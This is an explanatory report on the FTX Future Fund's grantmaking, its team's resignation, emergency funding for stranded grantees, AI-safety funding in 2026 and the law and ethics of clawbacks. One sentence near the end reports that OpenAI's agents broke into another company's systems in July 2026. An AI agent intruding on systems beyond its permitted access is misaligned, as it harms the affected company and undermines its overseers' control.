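# The FTX Future Fund team's resignation in November 2022 and what happened to its grantees

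## How the Future Fund worked and why its team resigned

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic programme, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, that supported work on artificial intelligence (AI) risk, pandemics and other threats to humanity's long-term future. It opened in February 2022 and had made grants and investments of about $132 million by mid-June. Its team of five resigned on 10 November. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and many people learned that grants they had planned their year around would probably not be paid.

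The fund grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with their money and careers. Some take well-paid jobs so they can donate their pay, which they call earning to give. Longtermists, the part of the movement most relevant to the fund, are concerned chiefly with how the long-term future goes. They mainly fund work on AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community.

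Sam Bankman-Fried appeared to be the movement's most successful case of earning to give. At 20, he set out to make as much money as he could and donate it, and he first worked as a trader. According to Courthouse News, he started the crypto hedge fund Alameda Research in 2017 and opened the crypto exchange FTX in 2019. Neumeister (2026), in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, ranks FTX at its height as the second-largest crypto exchange in the world. FTX held customers' money and coins while they traded, and it should have kept those deposits well away from Alameda, which made bets of its own, but it did not.

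### How the fund gave its money away

In its launch post, the FTX Future Fund (2022) planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could deploy up to $1 billion. Reynolds (2022) wrote in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the plan was to give $1 billion at a rate of $100 million a year, but both figures were for 2022 alone. Nick Beckstead ran the fund as chief executive, with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Avital Balwit had joined by June. The team's main goal for the year was to test ways of giving that would scale, presumably because five people can't read enough proposals to spend several hundred million dollars well.

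The most conventional test was an open call. Anyone with a project that needed $100,000 or more could apply between 28 February and 21 March, and the team aimed to answer most applicants within 14 days. It received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69, about 4%. In its first public update, from June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) judged that the call had gone somewhat worse than expected. It reported that most of the interesting proposals came from people already in the movement or working on its topics, and that borderline cases took up a lot of the team's time. A commenter on the update objected that three weeks gave outsiders with full-time jobs very little time to develop a fundable plan, so the short deadline may explain the shortage of outsiders better than the open-call method does.

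The team was keener on regranting, in which the fund authorised more than 100 people, called regrantors, to recommend grants from budgets it gave them. Each budget was between $100,000 and a few million dollars, out of a pool of over $100 million. The team screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the EA community. Approval typically took less than 72 hours. The fund also paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants.

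The regranting program was meant to use knowledge that a five-person team would not have. One regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a Berkeley law student, and recommended a grant so that Leach could work on biosecurity full time. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. That speed was an advantage, but it also meant that people were making career decisions based on a promise from a funder a few months old. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

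The staff also found and made grants themselves. They made only 25 this way, but these included $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another longtermist grantmaker, and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups. The FTX Future Fund figures for mid-June show how lopsided the result was. They are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly.

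| Route | Grants and investments | Money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M |
| Regranting | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

Most of the grants came through regrantors, but most of the money went to grants that the staff chose themselves. The fund had passed its $100 million minimum in under four months, and it expected to make about $25 million more in grants soon.

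The fund gave the most money to effective altruism itself ($34 million), followed by biological risk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) and AI ($20 million, about 15% of the total). AI received 76 grants, which was 29% of all grants and more than any other cause received. The 15% probably understates the fund's support for AI safety, since some of the effective altruism money went to student groups and events that steer people into that field.

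The Future Fund's AI grants varied widely in size. Ought, a research organisation, got $5 million to build Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model, as part of its work on how people can supervise AI systems step by step. The mathematician Lionel Levine and his students and collaborators at Cornell got $1.5 million to work on the theory of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The ML Safety Scholars Program, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, got up to $490,000. Many individuals got smaller grants, such as Thomas Kwa, who got $37,500 for AI safety research.

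Across all causes, 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, while the 119 grants under $50,000 came to about $2 million. These small grants made up nearly half of the total number, and many went to students and people changing careers, who didn't have the reserves or lawyers that a large organisation might have.

### Who actually paid

"Future Fund" was the name of a programme, and its money came from several places. When a prospective applicant asked which entity would pay, Beckstead replied in the comments under the launch post that it depended on the circumstances. He said it could be FTX Foundation Inc., a non-profit company, or a board member's donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity from which a donor recommends grants. For an investment in a company, it could be a different entity.

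University administrators found this frustrating at the time. One at the University of California, Irvine, wrote under the same post that the university could not confirm the foundation's tax-exempt status, which it needed to do before it could waive its usual overhead charges. Some grantees appear to have received their money from Alameda or from North Dimension, another company in the FTX group. These details became important in November, because the bankruptcy filing covered 134 entities, including Alameda but not FTX Foundation Inc. Two people with similar grants could therefore be in different legal positions, which affected whether anyone could demand the money back.

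Grantees also differed in how much had reached them:

- **Promised but unpaid.** These people had an award and no money. If the agreement was binding, they could try to claim as creditors in the bankruptcy, with no assurance that anything would be left for them.
- **Part-paid.** These people had received an instalment and might already have hired staff or turned down a job on the expectation of the rest. They had a hole in their budget and also some FTX money in the bank.
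- **Fully paid.** These people had lost nothing yet. Their worry was whether they could safely spend, or keep, what they had.

### The collapse

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on Alameda's balance sheet. Reynolds explains that the balance sheet relied far too heavily on FTT, a token that FTX itself issued. Such a token keeps its value only while people trust its issuer, so doubts about Alameda and doubts about FTX reinforced each other. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money.

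FTX could not meet a rush of withdrawals because it had a shortfall of $8 billion, by Bitcoin Magazine's figure. It stopped paying out on 8 November. Binance made a non-binding agreement that day to buy the company, then backed out on the 9th. The Future Fund team resigned on Thursday the 10th. On Friday the 11th, the FTX companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive.

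The team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy in the US, but some summaries reverse the order. The mix-up may come from the way the news spread. The journalist Teddy Schleifer broke it on Twitter, and Gizmodo (2022) shows his tweet with the date 11 November, although the same report puts the resignation on Thursday. The order affects how one reads the letter, because its signatories were writing while FTX was still trying to find a rescuer and a month before the police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried.

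### The resignation letter

The team's resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund Team Has Resigned* (Beckstead, 2022), appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 10 November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues expressed sympathy for FTX's customers and gave two reasons for leaving. They could no longer do their work or process grants, and they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that paid for the fund. Their doubt about where the money came from made resignation the natural step, since the practical problem alone might have justified stopping work and waiting.

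The team then said that they did not have a full picture and were following the news online like everyone else. To the extent that FTX's leaders "may have engaged in deception or dishonesty", they condemned it "in the strongest possible terms". On 10 November nobody had been charged, and an unconditional accusation would have gone further than what the team said they knew, though the conditional wording may also have been legal caution.

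Most importantly for grantees, the team wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. They apologised more than once and acknowledged the "difficult, painful, and stressful position" this left people in. They also gave an email address and offered to answer questions as well as they could. They no longer worked for the fund, so they were offering this help personally and could not approve payments or commit the foundation to anything.

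A grantee who read the letter that evening still didn't know whether their own grant was among the "many". The team gave no list or total, and did not say who would now answer for the foundation or whether people with FTX money in the bank should spend it, return it or leave it alone. They also said nothing about what anyone in the movement had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct before that week, which commenters under the letter began asking about almost at once.

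### The signatories and Bankman-Fried since 2022

All five signatories have gone on working in public, most of them on AI.

- **Nick Beckstead**, the chief executive, had come to the fund from Open Philanthropy, the other main longtermist funder. He later co-founded the Secure AI Project, a group that supports AI safety laws in American states.
- **Leopold Aschenbrenner**, a team member from the launch, joined OpenAI, lost his job there in 2024 and that June published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read series of essays on how soon AI might surpass people. He then started an investment fund of the same name.
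- **Avital Balwit**, the last of the five to join, went to the AI company Anthropic and became chief of staff to its chief executive, Dario Amodei.
- **Ketan Ramakrishnan**, also on the team from the launch, joined the faculty of Yale Law School and has written on legal liability for damage that AI causes.
- **Will MacAskill**, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was the best-known member of the team. He has since worked at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

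A New York jury settled the condition in the letter a year later, when it convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, as Neumeister reports. Alameda head Caroline Ellison, FTX co-founder Gary Wang and head of engineering Nishad Singh pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund had named these three and Bankman-Fried as its major donors in its launch post, so every donor it named there now has a fraud conviction.

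Bankman-Fried has since argued mainly that his investments were sound, that customers would have got their money back, and that the trial judge should have let him show this. A federal appeals court rejected this argument on 12 June 2026. The judges held that FTX defrauded its customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money," as quoted in ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). On that reasoning, later repayments don't undo the crime. Another judge had already refused him a new trial in April.

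He has two outstanding requests on public record. He has applied to President Trump for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting but leave the conviction in place, according to Delouya in *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*. He also petitioned the US Supreme Court on 10 September 2026. The petition repeats the argument about excluded evidence and challenges the $11 billion forfeiture as an excessive fine, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), which draws on CNN's reporting.

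## Emergency funding and the dependence on a few large donors

When the Future Fund stopped paying, the one obvious place for its grantees to turn was Open Philanthropy, which funded the same three areas: AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and had nothing invested in FTX. But it wasn't ready to take over the Future Fund's grants, and it first responded by stopping most new grants of its own.

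### The pause and the call for affected grantees

In the days around FTX's bankruptcy, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced a pause on most new commitments in its three longtermist areas. He expected the pause to last about a month. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and pay what its core grantees needed to avoid serious disruption. It would also make some urgent grants, mostly small ones, if they looked very likely to meet whatever standard it settled on. People could still apply through its open calls, but staff would mostly delay evaluating their applications.

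Karnofsky also said that the funding bar, the level of expected good per dollar that a grant has to reach, would rise, though he didn't yet know how far. FTX's failure could raise the bar even for a funder with no exposure to FTX, because that funder would also have to consider projects that FTX would have funded. In an example with invented numbers, ten projects need $1 million each. The best would do 10 units of good, the next 9, and so on down to 1. Two funders with $3 million each can pay for the top six, so the weakest funded project scores 5. If one funder disappears, the other can pay for only the top three, and the bar rises from 5 to 8. The projects scoring 7, 6 and 5 lose out although nothing about them has changed, and some of them may have been the surviving funder's own grantees. If the survivor's fortune also shrinks and it has only $2 million, the bar rises to 9.

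Open Philanthropy's capital had fallen over the year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, while the number of people looking for longtermist funding was still growing.

Open Philanthropy then invited applications from people who had never received some or all of their promised money, and from people who had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or customers. People whose funding the collapse had disrupted in other ways could also apply, such as those who had expected a grant from a Future Fund grantee. The work had to fall within the three longtermist areas. The form was short, and one applicant reported that the instructions were to attach what people had already sent to the Future Fund and write nothing new.

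Staff would judge these proposals by the same new, higher bar as any other longtermist application, and they warned that a sizeable fraction might not meet it. Their only concession was to give some weight to stability and continuity, because the shock had been so sudden. They aimed to answer urgent cases by the applicant's deadline and others within six weeks, or longer if a case was close to the bar, which they were still working out.

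Open Philanthropy never published how many of these grantees it funded or how much they received in total. A commenter on the call asked for both figures five months later and got no reply. The only sum on record is the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy gave to help individual Future Fund grantees with career transitions, which would cover about twenty grants of $37,500. That sum excludes the organisations funded through the call, because their grants are listed among Open Philanthropy's ordinary ones.

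### Smaller and faster money

Six weeks was a long time to wait for grantees who relied on their grants to pay rent. On 13 November Nonlinear, a small effective altruism organisation, offered Future Fund grantees bridge grants of under $10,000, with an application that took less than ten minutes. It took the idea from Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research quickly. Nonlinear's staff and people who were earning to give provided the money. Nonlinear stressed that none of it came from FTX, as it hadn't decided whether spending Future Fund money was ethical or legal. Its budget was small, and it later closed applications and referred people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

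The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large donor to work on AI risk. It could already pay grants quickly through volunteers, who could each approve "speculation grants" from a budget. Tallinn doubled those budgets in response to the collapse, according to a comment that quotes the announcement, *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets*. By December about 20 volunteers had roughly $10 million between them, up from $4 million when the scheme began, according to SFF's *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*.

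Much of this was an advance on money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would have given anyway. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* explains that a speculation grant is deducted from whatever the next regular round recommends for the same organisation. With invented figures, an organisation that gets a $50,000 speculation grant and is then recommended for $80,000 receives another $30,000. If the round recommends only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. A commenter on the doubling understood that the regular budget wasn't growing, so SFF was moving money from its next round to the present. That still helps a charity that can't make payroll in December, but it does less for the field as a whole, which had permanently lost a donor.

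SFF could also fund only charities and projects hosted by charities. An independent researcher without a host could seek money from Nonlinear, which had a small budget, or from Open Philanthropy, which the same commenters described as short of staff time. Many of the Future Fund's smallest grants had gone to people in roughly that position.

### How Open Philanthropy set its new bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year, but Karnofsky didn't announce this until 30 January 2023. Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* describes how he and his colleagues chose a new funding bar. Team leads ranked nearly every longtermist grant from the previous 18 months, and some grants from FTX-funded bodies. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Sometimes they split a grant in two, because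 the first $1 million for a project may do far more good than the second.

They then worked out what they could afford each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. The annual budget varies less than the time span does. At a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in about 50. Finally, they divided the ranking into tiers and checked how far down the list different budgets would reach. They decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

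About 40% of the dollars Open Philanthropy granted to longtermist projects in those 18 months would have made tier 4, and about 70% would have made tier 5. Karnofsky offered 55% as a fair single estimate of the share that would still qualify, though he called the exercise messy and said it involved "a heavy dose of intuition". He didn't think the grants that fell short had been bad, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

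Some readers objected to a plan to spread the money over 20 to 50 years when transformative AI might arrive within 5 or 10. The reply from Open Philanthropy's side was that it might want a reserve for a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrives, when it would be clearer what to fund, and that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was a reason to hold something back. That's a decent argument for keeping a reserve, but it doesn't establish how large the reserve should be.

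Others wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said the uncertainty made their team more hesitant to start longtermist organisations than global health ones. People at Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to have their own tiers made public. The main objection was that readers would mistake a rating of one grant for a rating of the whole organisation. Open Philanthropy kept the list private, so although stranded grantees could learn that the bar for funding had risen a lot, they had no good way to tell whether their own projects met it.

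### Rescue, exit grants and insurance

People had begun arguing about how much to rescue as soon as Karnofsky announced the pause. One commenter on that first Open Philanthropy post urged the organization to increase its longtermist spending "quite significantly" for about a year. The commenter argued that temporary funding would sustain sound projects until they found another funder, while letting them collapse would discourage people from founding new ones.

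Another commenter answered that FTX's approval didn't prove a project should continue. The commenter warned that, with tech stocks down and a recession likely, bridge funding might have to last three years or more, and a new funder might never appear. If the weakest fifth of FTX's projects weren't worth funding, it would be better to give their staff three months' money to find something else to do. A third person suggested asking the former Future Fund team which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those, since the team had already done a lot of the assessment and the people and ideas were as good as they had been in October.

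The third suggestion seems the most sensible, although the former team's quick approval of a regrantor's pick meant little more than that one regrantor liked the project and nobody on the team saw a serious danger in it. The team had chosen some other grants itself. Open Philanthropy took a middle course. It held everyone to the same bar, gave some credit for continuity, and ranked some FTX-funded grants alongside its own. The $753,162 for career transitions looks a lot like the exit grants the second commenter wanted.

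Grantees who had already been paid faced the risk that FTX's bankruptcy lawyers would demand the money back. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's call, one person proposed that the organization guarantee some or all grantees against clawbacks. The guarantee might cost little, since many grantees might never face a demand, and it would spare people a lot of stress and needless caution. The commenter admitted that it might also make clawbacks more likely.

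Another commenter supported that last point by comparing a grantee to someone who has negligently broken another person's leg. Suing a philosophy graduate student with no insurance is hardly worth the trouble, but if the student is insured, it makes sense to sue and to refuse a low settlement. A student who has already spent a small grant would likewise be a poor target for a lawsuit until a foundation with billions of dollars promises to pay.

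Even so, this critic thought there was a good idea in the proposal. Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to replace their FTX money entirely so that they could set it aside, but full replacement costs as much as if a clawback were certain. Suppose the real chance of losing a $50,000 grant is 10% (again, an invented figure). Insurance then costs $5,000 on average, while replacement costs $50,000, and insurance stays cheaper even if it triples the chance of a demand. But a funder would replace money only for the people who set it aside, and many more might want insurance. The critic also wondered about people who felt morally bound to return money that no court would make them return. An insurer could match whatever they gave back from their own pockets, so that they would bear part of the cost.

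Open Philanthropy's staff replied that they didn't expect to offer anything of the kind, "for various reasons". They told people worried about clawbacks to apply through the normal form.

### When both large donors shrink together

Longtermists had more than one large donor in 2022, but this helped less than one might hope. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants across all causes that year, more than in any earlier year, while its available assets lost almost half their value. A second donor is good protection only if its fortune doesn't fall along with the first donor's. The FTX fortune came from crypto and Open Philanthropy's came from a technology company, and 2022 was a very bad year for both.

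Open Philanthropy's planning also depended, less obviously, on the Future Fund. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive wrote that it had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars eventually, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight (Berger, 2024). When FTX fell, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of all future money for catastrophic risks by more than half. As a rule of thumb, it assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic, so the good done by one more dollar is proportional to 1 divided by the total. If the total halves, the next dollar does twice as much good, and a funder should demand about twice as much from each grant.

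That forecast had influenced Open Philanthropy's own grants before the collapse. Open Philanthropy had helped pay for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, when FTX's huge commitments made money look plentiful and led it to lower its bar for grants. The grant would have failed the later bar, and Open Philanthropy eventually asked the charity that owned the building to sell it. Berger doesn't think failing a later bar makes a grant a mistake, since a funder that expects twice the money should make some grants that look worse when half of it disappears. He regretted the Abbey mainly because it made the movement look self-serving. He is right about the general point, but FTX's promises had still changed how Open Philanthropy spent its own money.

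The usual defence of relying on a few large donors is that nobody chose to. Few rich people wanted to fund this work, and in March 2024 Berger still saw little philanthropic money for AI risk apart from his own organisation's. Refusing to rely on FTX in 2022 would mostly have meant having less money even before FTX collapsed.

Spreading giving among many donors also has drawbacks. EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors in the movement, argues that a person giving alone hears about fewer projects, and mostly about the visible ones that least need more money. A fund's staff may see thousands of applications and learn what tends to go wrong, and the fund pays legal and administrative costs once instead of on every grant. EA Funds made this argument while asking for donations, but it is plausible. It supports sharing the work of assessing grants, but gives little guidance on how many large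 donors should fund them. A pooled fund with a dozen donors gets nearly all of these advantages and can survive the loss of any one donor.

### AI-safety funding in 2026

Much more money is now available, but most of it still comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The funding platform Manifund collects rough figures for the field in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which it updated on 1 November.

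| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |
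| Five others together | $31M | $89M |

By these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. These shares are approximate because some money appears in two rows, since these funders also give to each other. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is also its allocation for catastrophic risks, which may include work other than AI.

The funders also draw on fewer independent fortunes than their number suggests. Tallinn used to pay for SFF's grants alone, but in 2026 Moskovitz became the second donor to its main round, paying $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34 million. Moskovitz is also a donor to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share a panel of evaluators and split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants. Coefficient has broadened its donor base a little. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes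 in 2025, and over $200 million of that came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, more than double the amount from such donors the year before, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Among the newer funders, Astralis comes closest to what critics of concentration wanted. Manifund reports that Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

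The small early grants that many Future Fund grantees had relied on are a tiny part of this funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made over 820 of them since 2017, worth just under $35 million, announced in August 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons: its managers had other work that they thought more valuable, other funders now made similar grants, and the unusual grants they liked best created legal and reputational trouble for their parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million is going to start the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time team, takes applications at any time, and typically makes grants below $150,000. Longview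 is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, so donors are losing two established funds in the same year.

Far larger sums may come from the AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger told him that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much would arrive, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

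That differs from FTX, where all the money came from a handful of colleagues, but Anthropic's donors largely hold the same stock. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Its example is Redwood Research, which is funded by philanthropy and was called in by OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. If AI shares fall, TNW reasons, the money for such work will shrink just as the need for it grows. It is hard to dispute that the money would shrink, but whether the need would grow depends on why the shares fall, since a serious accident would make scrutiny more urgent and a stall in AI progress might make it less so.

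Funders have already begun to act on the money they expect. Coefficient raised its 2026 allocation for global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects others to give more, though it warned that this was "far from guaranteed". EA Funds quotes that decision with approval and wants a similar surge for AI, so that there are enough organisations to use the money when it comes. EA Funds may well be right that organisations take years to build and that waiting would be worse, but some of the people who take those early grants will be planning their careers around donations that nobody has made yet.

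## Whether grantees had to return the money

Most people with small Future Fund grants appear to have kept them, while many larger charities gave back some or all of their FTX money. Neither outcome was certain in November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI 2023) summarised a Reuters report that some university researchers had lost promised grants, while others were trying to repay theirs before anyone could order them to.

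### The law on clawbacks

A bankrupt company usually owes more than it can pay, and US law is meant to divide what remains fairly among its creditors. A company could prevent this by emptying its accounts the week before it filed, so the law lets the bankruptcy estate recover some earlier payments.

Preference claims cover payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so the period began on 13 August. The company must have been insolvent when it paid, with debts greater than its assets, and the payment must have settled a debt it already owed. A plain gift doesn't settle a debt, but an instalment due under a binding grant agreement might. A recipient can also argue that the payment was ordinary business for the company, or that the company got something new of equal value in return.

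Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained these rules on the Effective Altruism Forum within days of the filing. A bankruptcy professional replied that the ordinary-business defence would probably apply to grants. Another commenter doubted that the new-value defence would apply, because good charitable work returns no money to FTX. The grants may have improved FTX's reputation, but that could not be used to repay customers.

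Fraudulent transfer claims cover transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, in this case since 11 November 2020. The estate can argue either that the company moved the money to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors or, regardless of motive, that the company was insolvent and got too little in return, as with most donations. Despite the name, the recipient need not have done or known anything wrong. Recipients who acted in good faith have a defence only if they also gave something of value in exchange.

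A 1998 law protects some donations to charities from these claims, but only if the donor is a natural person, and FTX was a group of companies. The law also doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors.

FTX Foundation Inc., which had paid some of the grants, never went bankrupt, but its grantees could still have to return the money. If Alameda paid the foundation, the foundation paid a researcher, and the estate can undo Alameda's payment, section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the estate seek the money from the researcher. The researcher can keep it by showing that they took it for value, in good faith and without knowing that the estate could undo the earlier payment. Whether charitable work counts as value was again unclear. The researcher's landlord was at much less risk, having provided a flat in return for normal rent.

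This also meant that the 90-day test might apply to the date Alameda paid the foundation, rather than the date the grantee received the money. If FTX paid an employee an ordinary salary, and the employee gave some of it away through a donor-advised fund, the estate might have no improper payment to undo. However, a court can sometimes treat a group of related companies as one, in which case the foundation's separate status would have made little difference.

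Grantees with a binding agreement who had never received their grants could claim as creditors even if the court hadn't sent them a notice, but their claims would be unsecured. Secured creditors, such as a lender with a mortgage on an FTX building, are paid first from the value of their collateral. Unsecured creditors share what is left, which in November 2022 looked like very little.

Grantees also heard very different estimates of how likely they were to face claims. Open Philanthropy's counsel wrote that anyone paid by a bankrupt FTX company in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing would probably be asked to return the money. According to one commenter's notes from a call with lawyers, preference claims against grantees were "very unlikely". Both could be right, because demand letters cost almost nothing and the estate had reason to send them even where it would never sue.

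### The dates in the Lightcone case

The estate did sue Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley. It alleged six payments in 2022.

| Payment | Days before the filing | Within 90 days | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 253 | No | Yes |
| 8 July | 126 | No | Yes |
| 13 July | 121 | No | Yes |
| 18 August | 85 | Yes | Yes |
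| 20 September | 52 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 October | 39 | Yes | Yes |

A preference claim could have covered only the last three of the six payments, and the August payment fell inside the preference period by five days. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the case as a fraudulent transfer claim, which can cover all six.

Lightcone might have had the most room to argue over the March payment. Some people on the forum believed that customers' deposits were safe until a crypto crash in May 2022, which would mean FTX was solvent in March. Others thought FTX had mixed customers' money with its own from the beginning. But the timing of the insolvency matters only if the estate argues that FTX got too little in return for the payment, because a claim that FTX meant to defraud its creditors doesn't require insolvency.

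### Whether grantees ought to return it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with a large following in the movement, argued on 12 November that grantees who had done their work owed nothing back. Nobody expected refunds from FTX's electricity supplier or from the plumbers who worked on its building, he reasoned. He saw grantees as people who sell good deeds for less than they are worth, and he didn't think that choosing badly paid work should give someone a weaker claim to their wages than a power company has to its bill. He added that grantees couldn't have known about the fraud, since professional investors with far better access to FTX had missed it.

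Yudkowsky made an exception for grantees who could no longer do the work. He thought they should perhaps keep enough to cover a month of looking for a job and return some of the rest, once it was clear the money would reach customers. He also called one argument for going further "completely valid". According to this argument, FTX's leaders said they were making money in order to do good, so returning it denies them that good and discourages the next person who considers fraud for a noble cause. But he thought this burden should fall to people who could easily afford it, and suggested that some future billionaire might repay the whole amount with interest.

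The comparison with the power company fits wages better than grants in general. FTX paid for electricity and used it to run its exchange. A biosecurity project gave FTX nothing its creditors could use, so the law treats the two payments differently. But a researcher who spent the summer working for a salary gave up that time whether or not the work benefited FTX's creditors.

Someone outside the movement replied on the forum, accepting much of this but objecting that people were applying it to money grantees still had in the bank. If FTX had never paid a grant, the money would have been in its own accounts in November and gone to its creditors. The commenter saw no reason to treat the money differently because it was in a grantee's account. They argued that an agreement with FTX about how to spend it couldn't settle the matter, because FTX had no right to make that agreement with customers'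 money.

The reply also suggested that grantees write to FTX's new chief executive and say they were setting the money aside. A commenter warned readers not to do this without a lawyer, and the reply's author withdrew the advice but kept the moral claim. The warning was sensible, because someone who sent the money back outside the proper channels might have to pay it a second time.

Another commenter agreed that people should avoid spending the money but wasn't sure they owed all of it. The commenter reasoned that FTX had also run a real business, so perhaps only part of each grant was stolen and returning something like 20% would be fair, and that legal fees might use up much of whatever was returned. The author answered that customers had never asked grantees to make those judgments for them. That seems right, at least for people who could leave the money untouched for a year or two while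 the court worked it out.

Yudkowsky and his critic therefore disagree mainly about money that a grantee has not spent but could still earn. Yudkowsky's argument covers people who are "still going to perform that service", but his critic thinks they have no right to start performing it.

Three years later, *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow's Mite* (2025), a post by Elizabeth of the blog Aceso Under Glass, reopened the question. A commenter on the post distinguished between individuals and charities. An individual who does the work gives up the chance to sell that labour to someone else. A cancer charity that gets $500,000 from a fraudster and spends it on cancer research gives up nothing comparable, because it exists only to fund that research. On this view, a charity may owe money it has already spent. The argument is convincing for a charity with other donors and a steady programme, but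 much less so for one that hired people or signed a lease because of the grant.

Elizabeth had received two grants, worth $33,000 in total, to find and train research analysts. She had spent about 80% of the money, roughly $26,400, on her own salary and on the researchers she was trying out. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critic would ask her to return that money, but a charity in her place might owe it under the commenter's distinction.

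The views differ on the remaining $6,600 or so. Elizabeth's original project had finished, but before the collapse her regrantor had let her move the money to any reasonable project, and she had a long list of them. Under Yudkowsky's argument, she could do one and keep the money, although he would also see a reason to give it up, since she could afford to. His critic would have her return it. Elizabeth decided that starting a new project would reward the theft, because FTX had in effect approved every project on her list.

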